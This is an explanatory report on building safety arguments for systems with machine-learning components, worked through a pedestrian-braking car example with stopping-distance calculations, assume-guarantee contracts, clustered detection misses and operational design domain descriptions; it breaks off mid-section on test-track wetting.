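# Safety arguments built on models of a system and its surroundings, and why machine-learning components make them hard

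## What a safety argument is and what it assumes

A safety argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The argument and its evidence together are called a safety case. Companies that build aircraft, railways and medical devices write safety cases, and in many of these industries a regulator must find the case convincing before the system goes into service. The practice is spreading to self-driving cars. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for them in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and the proposed text required manufacturers to document a safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

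The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) explains how to draw a safety argument as a diagram and names its parts. A claim is a statement that somebody could dispute, such as "this system can tolerate the failure of any single component". Smaller claims support it, and still smaller ones support those, down to evidence such as a test report or an analysis of how parts fail. Context tells the reader where a claim is supposed to hold, and the standard allows a claim to be asserted as true only in a specified context. An assumption is a statement that the arguer knowingly leaves unsupported, and everything beneath it in the argument depends on it. The diagram lets readers find any step they don't believe, but drawing it doesn't prove the claims.

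### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Take a car with a camera behind the windscreen. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera's pictures, and an ordinary computer program decides from the network's reports whether to brake. Cut down to four lines, its safety argument might run:

- Claim: the risk that the car hits a pedestrian because it failed to brake is acceptably low.
- Context: city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight, dry road.
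- Supporting claims: the network reports every pedestrian in the car's path from at least 25 metres away, and the car stops within 21 metres of travel after the report.
- Evidence: the network's results on labelled test pictures; reviews and tests of the braking program; stopping trials on a track.

The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is standard. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so if the brakes engage half a second after the report, it has already travelled 7 metres. Braking to a stop from speed *v* with deceleration *a* then takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), or about 14 metres for firm braking at 7 m/s². The car therefore stops within about 21 metres, with 4 metres to spare.

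If the road is slippery enough to halve the deceleration, the braking distance doubles and the total stopping distance rises to between 34 and 35 metres, so a report at 25 metres comes too late. The car hasn't changed, but the argument fails because a statement in its context is no longer true.

### What ordinary software gives the arguer

Engineers have an established way to defend the claim about the braking program. They list the hazards (the car fails to brake for a person, or it brakes hard when no one is there and is hit from behind), judge how likely and how serious each one is, and write safety requirements to address them. From those they derive requirements for the software, then a design, then code. One software requirement might be that the program commands full braking within a tenth of a second of a report that a pedestrian is in the path and less than 25 metres ahead. A few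 lines of code implement this, and engineers can test them by sending the program such a report and timing the response. An assessor can trace a hazard down to the code that addresses it, or trace any line of code back to the hazard it is there for.

The assessor can also read the design. Conditions in a program use terms such as "distance" and "less than", which mean the same to the assessor as they did to the programmer. Code also fails in familiar ways that the assessor can look for, such as a number too large for its storage or a program that loses its data when it restarts. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, lists code analysis and requirements tracing among the traditional ways to check software, and adds that they may not be enough for components that learn.

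The car industry's standard for this work is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its first edition, *Road vehicles* (2011), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, but not how well a system performs when it is working normally. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the procedure assumes engineers can specify completely what a component should do and can check each refinement against its specification. That assumption holds for a braking program but not for the neural network that supplies its input.

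### How a network comes by its behaviour

The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. In a typical design, each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, sets negative sums to zero and passes the results to the next layer. The final output is a set of scores for regions of the picture, each measuring how strongly the network rates that region as a pedestrian. A network for this kind of work commonly has millions of weights.

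Nobody chooses them one by one. They start out random. People go through a large collection of street pictures, draw a box around each object and attach a label to it. A training program runs a picture through the network, compares the scores with the boxes, and sums up the disagreement in a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out for every weight *w* whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the loss, and nudges the weight that way:

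*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small step size. After a great many repetitions the scores mostly agree with the boxes. The developers freeze the weights and install the network in the car. It is now an ML component, a part of a larger system whose behaviour came from data.

An assessor cannot read the weights as a design, even though they completely determine the network's answer to any picture. No weight stands for a leg or a pushchair, and no line in the file corresponds to "brake for children too". Training adjusts the weights so that the network's answers agree with the labels, whatever features of the pictures produce that agreement. The National Academies mention a network for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as its main sign of a bear. If a programmer had written that rule, a reviewer would have seen it in the code and removed it.

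Training is also unstable. Salay and colleagues point out that training a second time on the same pictures can produce quite different weights, even when the two networks behave alike. So what an assessor learned about the inside of one version might not apply to the next.

### The "4+1" principles

The safety standards for aircraft, railway and car software differ considerably in vocabulary and requirements. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identified four principles that the standards share, plus a fifth that applies across the other four. Developers have a usual way of meeting each principle for code, but all five are hard to meet for a trained network.

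The first principle is that safety requirements must address the ways in which the software could contribute to a hazard. For ordinary code, analysts work back from the hazard and write down the particular failure that would cause it. For example, the software in some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate, could register one keystroke as several and turn 10 millilitres an hour into 100. A requirement against that is easy to state and test. Missing a pedestrian is just as easy to name as a failure of the network, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This leaves a semantic gap, which is a difference between what the designers intend and what is in the written specification.

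Requirements then have to keep their intent as engineers break them into smaller ones. With code, reviewers can compare each smaller requirement with the larger one it came from, though they sometimes miss a mistake. The Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993 had a sensible requirement that the braking devices on its wings and engines must not deploy in the air. Its software defined "on the ground" as more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the wing spoilers alone, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The crew had banked the aircraft against a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind, so one gear touched down first, and its wheel skidded on standing water without spinning up. Neither condition was met, so the devices did not deploy, and two people died. The software met its detailed requirements, and investigators could find the mistake in them because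 they were written down. With a neural network, the written steps stop early. Developers can specify how many night-time pictures the training set should contain, but no requirement links the pictures to the network's weights.

Another principle is that the software must satisfy its requirements. Engineers test code against each requirement, review it, and for the most critical functions sometimes prove mathematically that it complies. Hawkins and colleagues cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose descent engines probably shut down too early because of a software error. Engineers had not tested the program enough with brief signals from the touchdown sensors. A trained network, however, has an error rate, so the claim in the car's argument that it "reports every pedestrian" is false from the start, and the developers have to estimate how often it misses one.

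Software can also meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions, so developers must look for hazardous behaviour and deal with it. For code, they examine the design and ask what else it could do. On a Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005, a unit that measures the aircraft's motion had correctly excluded data from a broken accelerometer since the part failed about four years earlier. When the back-up also failed, the unit started using the broken accelerometer again, because a restart had erased the record of its failure. A developer who asked what a restart erases might have caught this flaw in the design. A neural network's equivalent decisions lie in its weights, which developers cannot examine in this way.

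The "+1" principle is that confidence in the other four should be proportional to the software's contribution to the risk. For code, engineers gather more and stricter evidence where more depends on it. No separate system backs up the computer that controls the Boeing 777 in flight, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised protection, which lowers the demand on the software. Engineers can rank the risk from a missed pedestrian in the same way, but they lack many of the usual ways to gain more confidence in a network. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and judged that about 40 per cent, such as a rule about reusing variable names, did not apply to an ML component. The highly recommended techniques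 that did apply were mostly those for the lower risk levels.

### Hazards without a fault

The context line in the car's argument (city streets, 50 km/h, daylight and dry roads) describes the braking car's operational design domain (ODD). An ODD is the set of stated conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to work. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system designed for freeways in daytime and good weather.

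Such a line leaves much of the world undescribed. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a British body known for its rules on writing car software, covers the other agents that use the road network, the weather, and how those agents interact with their surroundings. It also treats the vehicle's whole life, from development to decommissioning, as a context for the argument. The task can be as open-ended as the surroundings. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. People fill in the details of such a goal on the way, but with an autonomous system, the machine makes those decisions.

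Suppose that on a dry, bright day a man steps off the kerb carrying a large carton that hides his head and chest. The training pictures contained few people like that, so the network gives him a low score and the car doesn't brake. All the conditions of the ODD hold, the camera and wiring work, and the program runs as written. The carton is a triggering condition, a circumstance in the surroundings that turns a latent weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour.

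The weakness can be of two kinds. A performance insufficiency means that the technical system doesn't reliably do what its developers specified, as when the specification covers people carrying things but the network doesn't reliably detect them. A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in the statement of what safe behaviour is. For example, if the developers wrote "persons on foot" and didn't think of wheelchair users, a network could meet that requirement exactly and still be dangerous. Both can occur in one street scene, and it isn't always obvious afterwards which was responsible, because a vague specification makes it hard to tell whether the network met it.

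These hazards fall outside ISO 26262 because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance in a system free of such faults. Its introduction singles out machine learning as an area where these insufficiencies matter. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of road-vehicle systems that contain AI components, including the errors and insufficient outputs of those components.

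### The two models

A safety argument for the car therefore needs two descriptions. A system model describes the parts of the system, how they behave and how they fail. A context model describes the system's surroundings, including how they affect its behaviour. In the stopping-distance calculation, the half-second delay and the strength of the brakes are part of the system, and the grip of the road is part of its context.

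In this report, "model" means only an explicit description that people or tools can reason with. Machine-learning engineers use the word for the trained network itself, which this report calls "the network" or "the ML component".

For most of the car, engineers can write the system model from drawings, data sheets and code. They know what the brakes do when a hose leaks and what the program does when a report arrives late. For the network, they can record the inputs, the outputs and how often it was wrong on the test pictures, but they have no account of the steps in between that would let them predict what it will do with the man and his carton. The context model also has to contain more than the ODD. The word "daylight" is enough to define a condition of use, but arguing that the car is safe in daylight also requires knowing how a low sun affects the picture and what else might appear in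 front of the camera on the street.

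## Why the argument needs a model, and what an undefined input space takes away

Given a description of the car and one of its surroundings, the safety argument comes down to a short piece of logic. Let *A* stand for the assumptions about the surroundings: city streets, at most 50 km/h, daylight, a road with enough grip. Let *G* stand for the guarantee that the network reports every pedestrian in the car's path from at least 25 metres away, and *S* for the car stopping before it reaches them. There are three premises:

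- Context premise: *A* holds wherever the car drives.
- Network premise: whenever *A* holds, *G* holds.
- Braking premise: whenever *A* and *G* both hold, *S* holds.

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept *S*. On an icy street, *A* is false, and the other two premises don't apply because they only cover streets where *A* holds. Without the network premise, the brakes work on a dry street, but nobody has a reason to think they will engage in time. The car may still stop in either case, but the argument gives no grounds for expecting it to.

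The network premise is an assume-guarantee contract, a promise that a component has a stated property whenever stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes such a contract as

∀*i* ∈ *I*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

In words, for every input *i* that meets the assumptions, the ML component's output *M*(*i*) meets the guarantee. The input space *I* is everything the component could receive in operation. For the car, this is every picture the camera could deliver.

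A contract is easy to satisfy if its assumptions are narrow enough. If the developers excluded people carrying large cartons from *A*, the man with the carton would no longer be a counterexample to the network premise, but he would become a counterexample to the context premise, because he would still be on the street. Narrowing the assumptions only helps if something keeps the car out of the situations they exclude.

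### Where the network sits in the argument

*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a project on making software easier to certify, gives a fuller version of this logic for control systems. The requirement must follow from six premises together: a specification of the control software, and models of the world, the physical plant, the sensors, the actuators and the operator.

Their example is a thermostat that has to keep a room above a temperature *Low*. It switches the heater on when the reading falls below *Low* + Δ. The thermometer may be wrong by up to *ε* degrees, the room cools by at most *ρ* degrees a second, and the heater comes on at most *τ* seconds after the temperature crosses the line. Shankar and colleagues put the delay at about 0.7 seconds: half a second for the thermostat's cycle and a tenth each for sampling and sending the reading. In the worst case the room is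 already at *Low* + Δ − *ε* when the reading crosses the line, and it loses another *ρτ* before the heater starts. So the room stays warm enough as long as

Δ ≥ *ε* + *ρτ*

A sceptic can test any part of this argument. They can check the thermometer against a better one, or open a window and time how fast the room cools.

The car has a camera and a network instead of a thermometer, and no *ε* bounds their error. A thermometer that is off by half a degree in a cold room still shows that the room is cold, but the network can stop detecting a pedestrian because he has picked up a carton.

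In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) separate the conventional part of a system, the controller and the physics of the vehicle, from the camera and the network. If the conventional part is safe whenever the network's outputs satisfy some condition, and the outputs do satisfy it, then the whole system is safe. They can automatically compute the weakest such condition, which is no stricter than safety requires. But they consider it infeasible to check formally that the camera and network meet the condition, because the network is too complex and nobody can mathematically model the camera and the random conditions around it.

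A contract is also either met or broken, so a network that misses one pedestrian in a billion breaks it just as one that misses half of them does. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts cannot quantify how safe a system is once a component fails to meet them.

### Stopping distance and the grip of the road

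The braking premise looks like the easy one, but it depends on the context too. With the road's friction in place of a fixed deceleration, the stopping distance from speed *v* with a delay *t* is

*v·t* + *v*²/(2*μg*)

where *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. At 50 km/h with a half-second delay, that comes to about 19 metres at a friction of 0.8 (roughly dry asphalt), 40 metres at 0.3 (packed snow) and 105 metres at 0.1 (ice).

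The formula also gives the friction the car needs. A car that gets its report at 25 metres stops in time only if the friction is at least about 0.55, so the assumptions must define "enough grip" as at least that value. At a friction of 0.3 the car reaches the pedestrian at about 34 km/h, and at 0.1 at about 45 km/h.

The network may perform equally well in all these cases. It reports the pedestrian at 25 metres, and *G* is true. But the range needed depends on friction, which the camera doesn't measure. A picture can show snow, but a thin film of ice can look like a wet road. An engineer therefore couldn't tell from the network alone whether 25 metres is enough.

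Burton lists driving slower in certain weather as one way to ease the demands on an ML component. By the same formula, the car could stop within 25 metres at about 39 km/h on packed snow or 23 km/h on ice. But the car needs an estimate of the friction to pick the right speed.

### Missed frames and missed pedestrians

Developers usually test a network one image at a time. Suppose the test shows that it misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. The camera takes 30 frames a second, and the pedestrian comes into view 38 metres ahead. The car closes that distance to 25 metres in a little over 0.9 seconds, so the network has about 28 frames to detect the pedestrian. For simplicity, assume that one detection is enough for a report.

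If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing all 28 is 0.05²⁸, or about 4 in 10³⁷. But the same 5% could also come from a network that detects 95% of pedestrians in every frame and the other 5% in none. Over a million such encounters, this network would miss about 50,000 pedestrians entirely, while one with independent misses would almost certainly miss none.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that the chance of a miss depends only on what happened in the previous frame, and it keeps the overall miss rate fixed at 5%.

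| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all 28 frames |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent misses) | about 4 in 10³⁷ |
| 50% | about 4 in 10 billion |
| 90% | about 0.3% |
| 99% | about 4% |
| 100% (the same pedestrians every time) | 5% |

Real misses are likely to cluster. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which persist from one frame to the next. One of its examples is a distant black car that absorbs a laser scanner's light pulses. The man's carton is also still there in the next frame. Some misses are isolated, though. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases where a detector misses an object in a single frame but finds it in the frames immediately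 before and after. A tracker, a program that remembers recent detections, can bridge such a gap.

The length of detection gap the car can tolerate without crashing depends on the rest of the system. In a scenario with a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a detected car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle avoided more collisions as the share of successful detections rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. These are simulations of particular manoeuvres, so the 75% figure can't be applied to other cars, but they show why the safety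 argument has to account for the length of the gaps.

*The missing link* (2021) builds this into the structure of a safety case. The hazard depends on a sequence of errors, but the network processes one frame at a time, so the argument needs a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of that sequence from the probabilities of single-frame errors. The expression can change with the driving conditions. Burton likewise states the requirement for a pedestrian detector over sequences of *N* images. Both approaches still require knowing how misses in different frames depend on each other, but they let an assessor see that this knowledge is missing.

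### Three ways for an input space to be undefined

A one-megapixel colour camera with 256 levels for each of three colours can deliver 256^3,000,000 different pictures, a number with more than seven million digits. As a set of possible pictures, this input space is well defined, but almost all of the pictures look like static. Nobody has defined which of them could come from a city street in daylight, or which of those show a pedestrian.

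Sometimes the argument fails because nobody listed a relevant feature, such as the carton. *A* holds but the network fails, so the network premise is false, and the developers did not know that they needed to exclude cartons. Features that somebody has thought of are much less of a problem. Watson and colleagues tested TaxiNet, a network that helps guide aircraft along taxiways, and found that it estimated the aircraft's heading with 91.25% accuracy in bright images but only 53.87% in dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would have given about 73%, which is far from the accuracy in either condition. They could separate the two because somebody had thought of lighting. Their method relies on an expert to name a finite set of such conditions in advance, and it cannot add any that the expert leaves out.

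Other features on the list, such as "pedestrian" and "rain", have no definable boundary among images. Someone climbing out of a parked car may or may not count as a pedestrian, and spray from a lorry on a dry afternoon may or may not count as rain. Burton notes that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" needs refining: which characteristics make a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the network should find one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. Distance and the number of misses are easy to write down, but the characteristics are harder, and their definition eventually falls back on examples that people have labelled. This breaks the step from the evidence to the network premise, because two assessors could agree on everything visible in a test picture and still disagree about whether the network passed.

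Finally, the surroundings can change within seconds, as when a car comes out of a tunnel into low sun, or over years, as when electric scooters appear on streets that had none when the developers took their training pictures. If a change makes an assumption false, the context premise fails. A change can also weaken the argument while the assumptions stay true as written, which is harder to notice. "City streets in daylight" still describes a street full of scooters, but the evidence for the network premise came from streets without them. Burton says an argument must also show that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation, which testing before release cannot do alone.

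The remedies also differ. A wider search for hazards might find the carton, but it won't define what counts as rain. Even an excellent definition of a pedestrian won't address new kinds of scooters that appear next year.

### The semantic gap

The missing definitions are part of the semantic gap between intention and specification, which ordinary software has as well. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, separates requirements, written in the language of the world, from specifications, written in the language of the machine. For example, "Don't run anyone over" is a requirement, and "Output a score above 0.5 for each region that matches a labelled box" is a specification. To show that the specification captures the requirement, someone has to understand both the world and the machine. Shaw considers this step particularly hard because people are so bad at describing fully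 what they want.

Some of what they leave out is implicit, so a careful reader could work it out from other documents. Some of it is tacit, meaning that nobody has recorded it and often nobody is aware of it. Shaw recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room, which gave the operators less control than the company had hoped. Experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around. They could no longer hear or smell the machines from the control room, and presumably nobody had included those cues in the requirements.

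Machine learning widens the gap by moving decisions from the written specification to the labelling of training data. Burton describes training data as standing in for a detailed specification of safe behaviour. The developers write a page about pedestrians, and then the annotators who draw boxes around pedestrians determine what the network learns through many small decisions, such as whether to box a person pushing a bicycle or someone visible only as a reflection in a shop window. Each decision is part of the specification, but few appear in a document that an assessor could review.

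One current idea is to have AI help write the specification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that safety requirements for learning-based systems rarely arrive as complete formal specifications. It proposes that foundation models (large general-purpose networks, often trained on text and images) draft candidate requirements, which formal checks, evidence and human reviewers then test. *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* describes a similar prototype from the DesCert team, with tools that search the drafts for conflicts and gaps. This could save a lot of labour, but the checks compare requirements with each other and with properties that engineers have stated separately. Drafts that omit wheelchairs can therefore pass every check if the engineers' properties omit them too.

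### From complexity to assurance uncertainty

The gap comes partly from complexity. A city street has more relevant features than anyone can list, the network has more weights than anyone can interpret, and the task includes judgements that human drivers never had to explain. Each of these makes it more likely that the specification or the network is inadequate in a way the developers don't know about, which would make the safety argument incomplete or invalid. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace assurance uncertainty, the lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid, to complexity.

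Uncertainty about a network is different from a high failure rate. Developers who know that a network misses 5% of pedestrians whatever the conditions have a bad network but little uncertainty about it. A network that misses only 0.01% in their own test pictures may be much better, but if they have no idea what those pictures leave out, they are far less sure how often it will miss pedestrians in use.

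Strigini (2023) gives a reminder that this affects conventional engineering too. Sometimes a carefully verified demonstration of safety is simply wrong, and he points to the Boeing 737 MAX and to the dangerous flaws that turn up in approved aircraft and have to be fixed. His example of a demanding target is an automated car that causes at most one death in 10 billion miles. Suppose a safety case claims exactly this rate, there is one chance in ten that the case is wrong, and the true rate would then be one death in 100 million miles. The expected rate is

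0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile

or about eleven times the claimed one. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The one in ten is invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real figure. But in a case like this, more tests that take the argument's assumptions for granted would barely improve the expected rate, while finding a hole in the argument could improve it a great deal.

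### The case for an explicit model

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi (2026) argue that the two obvious ways to support the network premise, specification and statistical validation, both need a model. Developers can specify what the network should do and verify that it does, or they can test it on a sample of inputs and infer how often it will fail.

Specification needs a model because whoever writes *A* and *G* has to state which features of the street matter and how they affect what the network should report, and such a statement is a context model.

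Statistics looks like a way around this, since testers can count failures without knowing what causes them. Burton's earlier paper shows where the model comes back in. Since nobody can prove the contract for every input, he replaces it with a weaker condition:

P(*G* holds | *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

where *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability that the component meets its guarantee. The probability weights each input by how often it occurs in the car's ODD. That weighting is a description of the surroundings, and Burton concedes that nobody can characterise it perfectly for something as complex as driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation, and the inference from test results to performance on the road includes what he calls a "leap of faith". He wants enough different kinds of evidence to make the leap as small as possible.

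### Arguments that fail easily

If arguments are likely to have holes, it makes sense to build them so that the holes are easy to find. Shankar and colleagues call an argument efficient when a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws by examining individual steps, without testing or analysing the whole system. Shankar calls such arguments "fail-big, fail-easy" in the slides *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*.

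Shankar and colleagues illustrate this with a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, 90 seconds after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people aboard died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed part of a duct that carried air at 470°C. The aircraft had a safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2004. In their view, it drew attention away from a simple requirement: fuel and sources of ignition must not meet outside the combustion chamber. An argument built on this one claim would have required a physical barrier between the fuel and anything hot, and a reviewer could have looked for the barrier and seen that it was missing.

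The project recommends precise claims, models and assumptions that people can validate, reusable tools, designs that keep separate concerns apart, and a rigorous chain of reasoning. Reuse matters because people are more likely to notice a tool's errors when it checks many programs. In another of the project's examples, engineers need to keep programs on one computer from interfering with each other. They could analyse every program's use of memory, or they could isolate the programs with a small piece of software and verify that software once.

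The braking program does well on this list. The network does badly on the first two items, because "reports every pedestrian" is imprecise and no one has a model of the network to validate. An efficient argument can still reach a false conclusion, but a flaw in it would probably show, so a reviewer who finds none learns a lot more than one who finds none in a four-hundred-page case about a trained network.

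### How much of this is logic?

Part of the thesis is clearly right. Two networks with the same 5% miss rate per frame can differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude in how often they miss a pedestrian in every frame. We therefore can't infer whether the car is safe from the per-frame rate alone. The argument must also account for how the misses depend on each other. Similarly, we can't determine from facts about the network alone whether 25 metres is enough.

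It is less clear that the argument needs an explicit model. A tester could stage a thousand street crossings and count how often the car fails to stop, without looking at individual frames or modeling how misses cluster. The tester would still have to assume that the staged crossings resemble future ones in whatever affects the result, but logically that assumption doesn't have to be detailed or describe causes. How much testing can show under such weak assumptions is a statistical question.

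Driving examiners pass learners after a short time on the road, without a model of the learner's brain. This works reasonably well because examiners know a lot about people. They can assume, without testing, that someone who can spot a pedestrian in a coat can also spot one carrying a carton. People have no comparable experience with networks. One network relied on snow in the background to tell two kinds of animal apart, which suggests how badly the habits of judging people might carry over. The demand for an explicit model therefore rests on an engineering judgement that people have poor intuitions about networks, so assumptions that nobody writes down are more likely to be wrong. That judgement seems right, but it could weaken as experience with particular networks builds up.

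Models can also introduce errors. *CUBICS* (2026) considers it infeasible to compile sound, fully integrated statistical evidence for claims about a whole automated driving system, and warns that attempts to do so are prone to modelling errors. It instead uses smaller contracts for one component at a time, and treats their assumptions and guarantees as opinions that can change over time. An opinion in this sense records how much evidence supports a statement, how much counts against it and how much is missing. This shows uncertainty that a plain true or false would hide, but somebody still has to decide which situations the contracts cover.

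A proof can show that the conclusion follows from the contingencies on that list, but it cannot show that the list is complete, which is the main worry for a city street. Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, holds that a belief is justified only if we are so sure of having considered every contingency that we cannot imagine new evidence that would change our minds. In his example, Alice reads the time off a clock without considering that it might be faulty, and her belief is true only by accident.

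Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that putting such arguments into formal logic improves them, or that any improvement is worth the cost. One of his concerns is that formal notation may limit the audience. This matters a good deal for the car, because the person most likely to notice that the list omits people carrying large cartons might be a delivery driver or a crossing guard, who is unlikely to read a page of logical symbols.

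## Describing the surroundings: from lists of conditions to causal models

The braking car's ODD is one line of plain English that a non-specialist could read: city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight, dry road. An assessor can conclude from it that the argument doesn't cover a motorway at midnight. But the line doesn't settle whether a shaded street counts as dry an hour after a shower, and two assessors who disagree have nothing else to consult. It also doesn't describe how rain would affect the car, so an argument based on it can exclude rain but can't estimate how much danger the exclusion removes.

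### Lists that a computer can check

Developers can replace the free text with a form. ISO 34503, an international standard for specifying ODDs, arranges conditions in a tree, with branches for scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as wind and fog) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A developer who has to fill in an entry for fog is less likely to forget fog, and an assessor can compare two ODDs entry by entry.

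Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that such taxonomies typically rely on natural language and give companies no standard way to pass an ODD from one tool to another. The standards body ASAM has been working on a machine-readable format called OpenODD. Skoglund and colleagues wrote their own version of the ISO tree in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Their template restricts some entries to a range, such as 2.7 to 3.2 metres for lane width. When they entered a speed limit of 31 where the template allowed at most 30, the tool generated no ODD and displayed the rule that the value broke.

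They judged that the result fully met their criteria for automatic checking and protection against accidental changes, but only partly met those for readability and traceability. The entries don't refer to the ISO standard, so someone has to transfer the meaning of each term carefully, and Pkl doesn't keep a version history. The checks only compare values with limits that people chose, so the tool accepts 30 even if that is too fast for the street.

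Any such format needs a rule for conditions that nobody listed. A restrictive ODD contains only what it lists, while a permissive one contains everything it doesn't exclude. Suppose the developers never thought of electric scooters. Under a restrictive ODD, a street with scooters is outside, so the context premise (that the assumptions hold wherever the car drives) is false as soon as a scooter appears. Under a permissive ODD, the street is inside, so the network premise has to cover scooters even though no test included them. Skoglund and colleagues chose the restrictive form, which is more cautious provided something keeps the car away from the scooters.

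### Conditions that depend on each other

A list of ranges treats each condition separately. Suppose the braking car's ODD allowed speeds up to 50 km/h and friction down to 0.3. A car doing 50 km/h at a friction of 0.3 would satisfy both ranges, but it could not stop in time after a report at 25 metres.

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call an ODD's list of parameters and ranges its taxonomy, and the relations among them its ontology. One of their examples of a relation is how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. They consider some relations almost impossible to define in advance.

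*SOCA* (Butz, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) reduces a traffic situation to a graph of zones on and around the road. Engineers work through the combinations of what each zone can contain and assign a required behaviour to each combination. For the braking car, the zones might be the pavement, the kerb and the lane ahead, each with or without a pedestrian, on a road with good or poor grip, which gives 2⁴ = 16 situations. A program can check that every situation has a required behaviour and that none has two conflicting ones, so it would catch a missing rule for a pedestrian at the kerb of a slippery road, which could be overlooked in prose. But the 16 situations are complete only for the zones and features that the engineers picked. They don't distinguish the man with the carton from any other pedestrian, and the method doesn't show how often each situation occurs or what causes it.

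The engineers could add more features. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) call choosing the right level of detail one of the major challenges. The list for an office robot needs to include what walls and doors are made of, because some sensors can't detect translucent ones. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, they want children and adults listed separately. But every extra feature multiplies the number of combinations, and twenty features with four values each give more than a trillion. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can write an exhaustive, detailed list of scenarios for an urban street.

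### Rain as a common cause

A Bayesian network, which is unrelated to a neural network, describes conditions by their probabilities and how they depend on each other. It consists of a diagram and a set of tables. Each variable, such as rain or friction, is a point in the diagram, with arrows leading to it from the variables it depends on. Each variable also has a table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of values those other variables can take.

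Suppose the developers want to extend the braking car's ODD to rain. Rain makes roads slippery, and it also makes the neural network more likely to miss a pedestrian. If both happen at once, the report comes late on a road where the car needed it early. The diagram has one arrow from rain to friction and another from rain to missed detections, with these invented probabilities:

| | Raining (probability 0.1) | Dry (probability 0.9) |
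|---|---|---|
| Low friction | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Missed detection | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Over all weather, friction is low with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, and the network misses a pedestrian with probability 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0029. An analyst who treats the two as independent multiplies these figures and gets about 1.7 in 10,000 for both together. But rain causes both, so the analyst should multiply separately for each kind of weather and then add:

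0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00101

This is about 10 in 10,000, or six times as many. About 99% of these cases happen in rain. If the developers exclude rain from the ODD after all, they lose a tenth of the driving, and the figure for the rest falls a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000. The free-text ODD also excluded rain, but it gave no way to calculate how much difference that made.

This calculation doesn't depend on what causes what. A tester who counted how often slippery roads and missed pedestrians occurred together over enough driving would also get 10 in 10,000, whichever way the arrows pointed. The direction of the arrows matters when someone changes something.

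### Wetting a test track

Testers who want to know how often the network misses pedestrians on slippery roads might hose down a track on a dry day instead of waiting for rain. This makes the track slippery, but unlike rain, it doesn't darken the sky or put drops on the windscreen in front of the camera.

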